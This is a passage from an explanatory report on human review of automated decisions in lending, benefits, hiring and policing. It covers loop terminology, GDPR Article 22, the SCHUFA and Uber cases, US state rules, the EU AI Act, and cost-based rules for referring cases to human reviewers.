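# Human Discretion and Oversight in High-Risk Automated Decisions

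## How an automated decision is made and where a person can enter it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, rank, flag or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to check who qualifies for a benefit, employers to sort job applications, and police forces to pick out people for attention. Some systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Simpler systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

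Laws increasingly require a person somewhere in the decision process, but a person can enter at several points and correct different problems at each. A review point is a place where a person can change, stop or send back what the software produced. An ordinary lending process has five review points.

### One loan application from start to finish

A woman applies online to an imaginary bank for a £10,000 loan to replace her car. The steps in this example are the usual ones.

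The process began long before she filled in the form. The bank's managers set a lending policy, which covered what kinds of loan to offer and how much loss from bad loans to tolerate. Their developers then chose a target, the outcome that the software would try to predict. No database records whether someone "will be a good customer", so they used a stand-in, which was whether the borrower misses three monthly payments within two years. A borrower who falls three months behind because an employer went bust, and later repays everything with interest, still counts as a failure. The developers also chose the data, which came from the application form, a credit bureau's file and the bank's own records of past loans. All of these choices belong to the earliest review point, designing the system. A mistake at this stage can affect every applicant, and an employee who later looks at a single file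 is unlikely to notice it.

When the application arrives, the software collects the woman's data and calculates a score. At this bank, the score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the percentage chance that she will miss three payments. The bank has set a cut-off of 20. It approves applications that score below 20 and refuses those that score 20 or above, so her score of 23 leads to a refusal.

What happens next depends on how the bank has set up the process. The software may refuse her without anyone reviewing the case. It may instead leave the decision open and send the case to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk. This is called a referral, and deciding referred cases is another review point. Or the software may display "refuse" as a recommendation, which takes effect only if a loan officer approves it. The officer can also override the recommendation by deciding differently.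 Approving recommendations looks much like deciding referred cases because an employee reviews a file in both, but the loan officer starts with a proposed decision and the underwriter, at least in principle, does not.

Designers need to plan when a system will refer a case to a person. The EDPS lists the belief that software will hand over unusual cases on its own as a common mistake. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way for it to stop. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which should pass a claim to a person when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. Our bank might refer every score between 18 and 25, or every file with two different addresses.

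The bank then sends a notice with the result and some explanation. If the woman complains, an employee can reconsider the refusal, and she can supply facts that the software never had, such as proof that the missed payments on her file belong to someone with the same name. But this review helps only those who complain. Levitina (2024) distinguishes human review before a decision is final from review that the affected person has to request afterwards, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Levitina also treats software and employees as parts of one compound decision process, and argues that organisations should set standards for reviewers' competence instead of just making sure that a reviewer exists.

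The last review point comes some months later, when analysts examine the results in aggregate to see how many applicants the bank refused, whether refusals fell more heavily on one group, and how many approved borrowers stopped paying. This can expose a pattern that no single file would show. The bank usually responds by setting a new cut-off or adopting a new model for later applicants, so the woman still has no loan unless the bank reopens her case.

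It is not always obvious which of these steps was the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the example, these are the score of 23, the word "refuse" on the screen, the officer's approval and the closing of the application. The officer's approval is a separate decision only if the officer thinks about the case. If officers routinely follow the score, the outcome is already decided when the score is produced. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

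### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them would miss three payments if the bank lent to them. "Positive" means that the software flags the person as a bad risk. A false positive is a person who would have repaid but whom the software flags, so the bank refuses them. A false negative is a bad risk whom the software fails to flag, so the bank lends and loses money. The errors might fall as follows at two different cut-offs.

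| Cut-off | Refused | False positives | Approved | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 90 | 850 | 40 |
| 10 | 300 | 220 | 700 | 20 |

Lowering the cut-off from 20 to 10 halves the bad loans and more than doubles the wrongful refusals. With the same model and data, the bank can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

A cut-off such as 20 might come from the bank's break-even point. If the bank loses £4,000 on a bad loan and earns £1,000 on a good one, it breaks even on an applicant whose chance *p* of failing to repay satisfies *p* × 4,000 = (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which gives *p* = 0.2, or a score of 20. This calculation leaves out the applicant's own loss from a wrongful refusal. The managers could include it, which would raise the cut-off, but whether to do so is a policy choice that they can't settle by collecting more data.

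False negatives are also easier to detect than false positives. The bank's repayment records show the 40 false negatives as unpaid loans, but analysts who rely on those records will miss the 90 false positives, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have paid.

### Benefits, jobs and policing

A benefit claim can be decided without a score. According to *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development automatically re-grants Jobseeker Support, its unemployment benefit, when a claimant meets every criterion. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* that a person will always conduct the review if a claimant challenges an automated decision.

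Hiring software often ranks applicants. It might rank 400 candidates for a recruiter who has time to read only 30 applications, so the cut-off depends on the recruiter's available time. The candidate in 31st place is rejected without anyone having decided to reject them.

The process is much faster for a police facial recognition alert. Software compares passing faces on camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer when the similarity score passes the cut-off. The officer then has perhaps a few seconds to compare the pictures and decide whether to stop the person. A false positive can lead the officer to stop an innocent passer-by, which a later complaint cannot undo.

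### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe human involvement in automated decisions in terms of a "loop". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives official definitions. With a human in the loop, the software only recommends, and a person must act before any decision goes ahead. In the commission's example, a doctor uses software to list possible diagnoses and then chooses one. With a human over the loop, or on the loop, the person supervises and can take control when something goes wrong, like a driver who changes a satnav's route halfway. With a human out of the loop, the software runs and no one can override it.

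Others use these terms differently. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish a person on the loop, who watches cases and steps in on exceptions, from a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews totals. People who approve every case start rubber-stamping when there are too many, people who watch for exceptions lose concentration, and people who review totals find out late about harm to individuals. Darapaneni and colleagues also describe layered arrangements. In lending, for example, software alone might handle small loans while an employee approves large ones. The 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI, summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, extend "on the loop" to cover the design of the system as well.

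The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate fields. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises the use of force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that "loop" confuses the flow of feedback with the making of a decision. It adds that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have a reason to claim a human in the loop without giving further details.

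Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal one. A person is constitutive if no decision would come out without them, and corrective if a decision would come out anyway but they could have prevented or changed it. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. Suppose one bank sends a refusal only after an officer has approved it, and another sends it at five o'clock unless an officer objects. If all the officers are off sick, the first bank's refusals pile up, while the second bank's go out unread. An influential scale of automation from 2000 nonetheless puts the two arrangements at neighbouring levels, as though the second were only slightly more automatic.

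The test sorts the five review points like this.

| Review point | If nobody acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | The existing design keeps running | Corrective, in advance |
| Deciding referred cases | The case waits | Constitutive, for those cases only |
| Approving recommendations | The case waits | Constitutive |
| Reconsidering after a complaint | The refusal stands | Corrective, for one past decision |
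| Monitoring results in aggregate | The pattern continues | Corrective, for future decisions |

Two of the rows need qualification. Baum and Laux count design as corrective only if people can revise it while the system is in use. Reconsideration fits their scheme awkwardly, because people in their corrective roles either catch a decision before it takes effect or change how the system treats later cases. A complaint may be better understood as opening a second decision process, in which the reviewer is the necessary link.

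Neither role guarantees much protection. An officer who clicks "approve" on everything has a constitutive role but protects nobody, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a switch can do more good. In 2017, England's Durham Constabulary introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had a constitutive role because they still chose between custody and rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool, showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Human involvement is meaningful only when the person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

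One employee may also hold both roles, approving each loan while watching for signs that the model has gone wrong. Baum and Laux doubt that a person working inside the process keeps enough distance to oversee it, and suggest having someone independent review the wider patterns. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same distinction and says this kind of delayed, periodic review is likely to spread because it can handle large volumes.

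### Rules, standards and discretion

The person is there partly to catch errors in the data or the code, but some decisions need a person because of the words the law uses.

A rule is a legal norm with conditions fixed in advance. If a benefit is open to people who earn less than £400 a week, software can apply the rule by comparing two numbers. A standard needs evaluation in each case. New Zealand's *Social Security Act 2018* obliges jobseekers to "take reasonable steps to obtain" suitable employment, without specifying a number of applications. Ten applications a week may be reasonable in Auckland but pointless in a town with one employer. An agency could operationalise the phrase by replacing it with something a computer can test, such as five applications a week. The software would count the applications correctly, but nobody would have considered whether five was reasonable for this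 claimant. "Suitable" is no easier to test, because the Act defines suitable employment as work that the ministry is satisfied is suitable for the person.

Lawyers call this property open texture. The wording doesn't settle whether it applies to some cases, so someone has to judge. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term, and H. L. A. Hart applied it to law. Rules have some open texture too (is a loan from a brother "income"?), but it affects only the occasional borderline case, whereas it can affect almost any case under a standard.

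Discretion, unlike a rule or a standard, is the authority to choose between lawful outcomes. One part of the *Social Security Act 2018* contains all three. Someone who leaves a job voluntarily "without good and sufficient reason", or loses it through misconduct, cannot receive a work-tested benefit for 13 weeks. The 13 weeks are a rule that a calendar function can apply, while "good and sufficient reason" is a standard. In misconduct cases, the ministry also has discretion not to apply the 13-week bar at all.

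Where people are needed in an automated decision depends on how the law is worded. If software can apply a legal test without losing its meaning, people are needed mainly to catch mistakes. Otherwise, a person has to apply the test at a review point where they have the facts and the power to act on them.

New Zealand shows why it matters where the line is drawn between rule-based and discretionary decisions. An amending Act that widens the use of automated decisions received assent on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page. 1News's *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quotes Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, as saying that automation was for "simple, rules based decisions". Work and Income likewise describes these as decisions that require no discretion. The ministry's own Automated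 Decision-Making Standard allows more. The version in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) calls any decision that needs judgement "discretionary", but lets the ministry automate such decisions once the responsible manager has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risk. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* complains that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning and that the ministry draws the line itself, which seems fair given the standard's wording.

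Germany's administrative procedure statute, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying the law.

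## When the law requires a human decision

German authorities may leave a case to software only if the case does not call for judgement. Whether most other laws apply depends on how much the software contributed to the outcome. The narrowest apply only if software decided alone, while the widest can apply even when an employee made the decision after seeing a software-generated score. Few of these laws require a person to make the decision. Many require only a notice and, if the affected person asks, a review of the decision.

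### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

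The article allows a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore lawfully refuse applicants automatically if it can show that automation is necessary and an employee reconsiders the refusals that applicants challenge.

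Under guidelines that European privacy regulators revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, such as an employee clicking "confirm" at the end. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

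A harder problem arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

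The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank probably couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

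The judgment treats the earlier step of scoring as the decision if the lender relies strongly on the score, but it does not define "strongly" or give a percentage. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. It is less clear whether the judgment covers a bank that refuses half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their files.

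The EU does not appear to have amended Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would help a lender whose employees could easily handle its applications by hand. The proposal appears to still be under negotiation. It is separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

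The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it as Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The change makes law roughly what European regulators had put in guidelines.

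The UK has also relaxed the restriction, so organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions. They still face tight limits if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A British lender is therefore freer to automate loan refusals than a French one, even though both countries define automated decisions in much the same way.

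### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, Article 22 led to one of Europe's largest privacy fines when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. These deactivations were temporary, but persistently low ratings led to permanent ones. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

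No person had to approve the deactivation before it took effect. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that one form of suspected fraud was taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A person who looked at the trip might have found that the usual road was closed. Without that check, a wrongly flagged driver lost money as soon as the software acted, and a successful complaint could only limit the damage.

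The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator passed the complaint to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton dates them to between 2020 and 2022. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which breached a separate article of the GDPR.

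Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It told reporters that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped, but the fine is for what Uber did up to 2022. Uber's statement also doesn't cover temporary deactivations, which can cost a full-time driver weeks of income.

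The only GDPR fine larger than Uber's is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. If the Uber fine survives the appeal, companies will have a strong financial reason to have a person review automated suspensions before they take effect. They will learn less from it about how thorough that review has to be, because the authority treated Uber's decisions as fully automated.

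### Software that replaces human decision-making

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, defined as a business using the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. This definition makes "substantially replaces" closer to "solely" than it sounds.

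*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An employee who fails any part of the test doesn't count, so the regulations still cover a business whose reviewer is a trained manager with full authority but never opens the file.

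In practice, California's rule may come close to the European position. Both depend on whether the human involvement is real, but California has put the test into binding regulations. Oddly, the test doesn't mention time, although a reviewer with ten seconds per file could hardly claim to have analysed it.

California's regulations also apply to fewer organisations than their wording suggests. A business is covered only if it meets at least one threshold in the state's privacy law: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not public benefits.

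A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology and give them access to information about how it reached the decision. It must also let them opt out, or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. In hiring, an employer need not offer either if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. So a rejected applicant may have a right to learn how the software ranked them without being able to require that a person reconsider the ranking.

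### Software that influences the decision

Colorado goes further with a new law that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the legislature replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI in May 2026, before the earlier law had taken effect.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or limiting the options. The law can apply even when a person made the final decision with great care.

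The covered areas are education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, including benefits. An organisation that uses a covered system must give notice beforehand. If the decision is adverse, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, the organisation has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person can then ask the organisation to correct errors in their data and to have a human review the decision, though it must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

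The law excludes calculators, simple spreadsheets and tools that merely summarise or organise information for a reader. More importantly, it covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer and an employee, and it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Uber's deactivations might well fall outside the law on both grounds, since Uber generally treats its drivers as independent contractors and suspected many of them of fraud. Although the law sets a very low threshold for influence, it can therefore miss a case that Article 22 covers.

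It is hard to prove from outside that a score "materially influences" a decision, because a rejected applicant cannot know whether the manager relied on the score or ignored it. The legislature let the state's Attorney General adopt presumptions to address this problem, and he adopted one on 19 November 2026.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The state presumes material influence if the output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". In other words, if the recruiter saw the score, the state assumes that it mattered. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

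- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority and expertise to carry out their own review.

Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps, but stating that a person made the final decision does not.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. If the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer would have no evidence to rebut it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier draft that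 addressed similar cases by presuming influence where an output limited the options or set a threshold.

Business groups objected to the law's breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that the law's threshold is far lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

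This objection has some merit, because the statute requires that an output actually affect the outcome, while the presumption applies once someone has looked at it. A manager who glanced at a score and ignored it now needs records to prove that. But only the employer could have such records. Under CCIA's alternative, authority on paper would be enough to escape the law, and employers already have that when their recruiters rubber-stamp a ranking.

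The evidence that rebuts the presumption also fits the statute imperfectly, because it shows that the manager worked carefully, and a careful manager can still be swayed by a score. If the Attorney General accepts a thorough review as a full rebuttal, Colorado's law will work more like California's than its wording suggests. Since departures from the software's output count in the employer's favour, some employers may be tempted to override a few recommendations just to create favourable evidence.

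### Colorado's law is on hold

For now, the state can't enforce any of this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department intervened. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the intervention was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order. xAI and the Attorney General then agreed to pause the case.

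The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved the pause on 27 April. Its order covers the 2024 law and any replacement from the same legislative session, including Senate Bill 26-189. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues, within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. The Attorney General cannot enforce the law against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

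If the 28 days began on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December 2026. But they may not have begun, because Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Either way, the law will probably take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. The order also rules out later penalties for violations committed while enforcement is on hold. If the court refused the injunction on 1 March, for example, the Attorney General could act on violations from the middle of March, but an employer that ignored the law in January would face no penalty.

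Enforcement will be fairly gentle even if the state wins. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the new law, and he must first give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. His office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding, while a rejected applicant could complain that it is too lenient. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law.

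### Laws that depend on the type of decision

Some laws attach duties directly to certain decisions or uses of software, regardless of how much the software contributed.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal data will almost always be high-risk.

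Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight, and most of it concerns the companies that build the systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the customer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

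- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override its output,
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as employers and banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires two people to check certain biometric matches.

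These duties make good oversight possible but don't ensure it. Article 14 requires that a loan officer can override a score, but neither article requires the officer to read the file before agreeing with the score. A bank whose well-trained officers accept every score might comply with both articles, at least on paper. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

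Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse, while level IV decisions have very serious and irreversible effects. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Departments therefore know whether a system needs a human decision-maker before the first case arrives, when they can still hire people to do the work. But the level depends on the department's own answers, and the directive doesn't bind private lenders or employers.

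The EU's Platform Work Directive would have covered the Uber drivers directly. It applies to people who find work through apps, whether or not they are legally employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account, or any other decision that harms them as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform can't suspend a driver automatically and offer a review later. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

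California has adopted a similar idea for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, around the end of September 2026. Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that employers may still use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but only with human oversight. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to workers who had lost their jobs by mistake because of monitoring software. The law does not help rejected job applicants, because it covers decisions about existing workers.

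### A recruiter hires the top name

Suppose software ranks 400 applicants for one job, and a recruiter hires the person at the top without opening a single application. The recruiter had the authority to choose someone else. The table compares this recruiter with one who sees the same ranking but also studies work samples and interviews candidates before choosing.

| Law | Hires the top name unread | Studies and interviews candidates |
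|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply to the candidates studied |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Probably apply | Probably don't apply to the candidates studied |
| California's regulations | Apply if the business meets a threshold | Don't apply if the recruiter passes the three-part test |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies, with no realistic rebuttal | Presumed to apply, but the employer can probably rebut |
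| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Applies | Applies |

In the EU, the recruiter who hires without reading the applications looks like the token human described in the regulators' guidelines. If an outside company supplied the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment supports the same conclusion, because the recruiter drew on the ranking about as strongly as anyone could. But that case was about credit scores, so applying it to hiring would extend it. The employer might rely on the contract exception, since the guidelines accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. With 400 applications, that argument would be hard to make under the present wording but easier under the Commission's proposal.

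The British employer doesn't need an exception unless the ranking used sensitive data, but it must inform the rejected applicants and give them a way to challenge the result. In California, the recruiter fails the human involvement test because they did no analysis, but the hiring exception may still leave applicants without an appeal. In Colorado, the employer must send a disclosure to each rejected applicant the law covers and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable, though nobody can currently enforce these duties because of the court order. None of these laws clearly requires the employer to have a person read the applications before rejecting them, though Article 22 might if no exception applies.

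The table simplifies the careful recruiter's case. If the recruiter has time to study only the top 30 applicants and hires the one ranked fourth, a person has clearly chosen among those 30. For the other 370, the cut-off was arguably a decision based solely on automated processing, even though the employer can truthfully report that a person chose the successful candidate.

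## Choosing which cases go to a person

The recruiter who had time for only 30 of 400 applications used the ranking to choose which 30 to read. Any organisation that can't have a person review every case needs a way to choose, and even an excellent reviewer can't help an applicant whose file they never see. The usual method is to compare what a review costs with what it is likely to save.

### Chow's rule

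C. K. Chow, an engineer working on pattern recognition, set out the standard rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine reading printed letters, for example, can either name a letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

When there are two possible outcomes, the rule refers cases whose probability falls within a band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the band for the simplest case, where every error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of *c*. The software refers a case if the probability of either outcome lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, and decides the rest alone. If a review counts a fifth as much as an error, the software decides alone only when one outcome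 is more than 80% likely.

In lending, the two errors have different costs. Suppose that a bad loan costs a bank £5,000, a wrongly refused good customer costs it £500 in lost profit, and a review takes £40 of an underwriter's time. If *p* is the applicant's chance of default, approving has an expected cost of 5,000*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 500(1 − *p*). Without a reviewer, the bank would choose whichever is cheaper, with a break-even cut-off of about 9%. The expected cost of the automatic decision is therefore the smaller of the two amounts, and the bank should refer the case when

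min(5,000*p*, 500(1 − *p*)) > 40.

The first amount exceeds 40 when *p* is above 0.008, and the second exceeds 40 when *p* is below 0.92. So the software approves applicants with less than a 0.8% chance of default, refuses those with more than a 92% chance, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

That band is very wide because the calculation assumes that the underwriter is always right. Suppose instead that a review removes only a share *r* of the expected loss. The bank should then refer a case when

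*r* × min(5,000*p*, 500(1 − *p*)) > 40.

| Share of the loss a review removes (*r*) | Chance of default at which referral pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% to 92% |
| 0.2 | 4% to 60% |
| 0.1 | 8% to 20% |
| Below about 0.09 | None |

The band disappears at the bottom of the table because the expected loss peaks at about £455, at the 9% cut-off. A reviewer who removes less than 9% of that loss saves less than the £40 the review costs. The value of *r* depends on how well people decide after seeing the software's answer, so a bank that overestimates it will pay for reviews that achieve very little.

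Using a fixed share also assumes that review never makes a decision worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption and instead assumes the reviewer has a constant error rate. Review is then worthwhile only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*, where *e* is the reviewer's error rate, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the cost of an error.

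A single confidence threshold can't suit decisions whose errors differ widely in cost. If a reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong and costs £40 a case, the software should refer cases in which its chance of being right is below 91% when an error costs £1,000, but below 55% when an error costs £100. If the software is right 97% of the time on some type of case, sending those cases to this reviewer would add errors even if the review were free.

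### What the calculation leaves out

Like the earlier break-even calculation, this one leaves out the applicant's own loss from a wrongful refusal. Suppose the bank valued that loss at £2,000 and added it to its own £500. With *r* at 0.2, the upper end of the band would rise from 60% to 92%, so many applicants whom the software now refuses without review would reach an underwriter. The £2,000 would still be an average, and a wrongful refusal would hurt an applicant who needs a car to get to work more than one whose current car still runs.

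Dignity is harder to quantify, and the bank's repayment records don't measure it. If *r* is 0.05, the formula sends no cases to a person, but someone could still reasonably object to losing a benefit without a human considering their case, even if an official would have reached the same result.

The formula also needs an answer that someone can check later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. No later event will settle whether a jobseeker took "reasonable steps" to find work. An agency could train software to predict what its officials would decide, but the calculation would then treat any prediction that matched the officials' decision as correct.

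### Learning to defer

Chow's rule refers cases based on how uncertain the software's prediction is, regardless of how good the reviewer is at that type of case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that trains the referral rule on the reviewer's errors. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction.

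The training uses past cases for which the correct answer, the software's prediction and the reviewer's decision are available. For each case the software decides, its error is added to a running total. For each case it refers, the reviewer's error is added instead, plus a fixed penalty for the review. Training adjusts the software's predictions and referrals together to make the total as small as possible. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's expected error is the same in every case, the method is equivalent to the older approach of applying a constant penalty to each referral.

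The researchers tested the method on simulated decision-makers because data on real ones was hard to obtain. One test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict reoffending. To imitate an inconsistent judge, they reversed 30% of the simulated judge's answers for defendants younger than average. The software learned to send the judge more older defendants and fewer younger ones. The best combinations of judge and software were more accurate than either the judge or an ordinary model alone, even though the judge was less accurate than the model overall.

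However, Madras and colleagues told the simulated judge, but not the software, whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. No real judge has this information, and for some defendants it is the answer the software was trying to predict. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find and use a reviewer's strengths, but those strengths were artificial.

Errors are hard to minimise directly in training because a prediction changes from wrong to right with nothing in between, so developers minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute that is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also gives the best combination of software and expert.

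In the COMPAS test of learning to defer, the system was less likely to send younger defendants to the judge because the judge assessed them less accurately. This makes the system more accurate, but it also makes access to a human depend on age. A court or benefit agency would probably do better to find out why its staff judge one group badly and fix the cause.

### When reviewers run out of time

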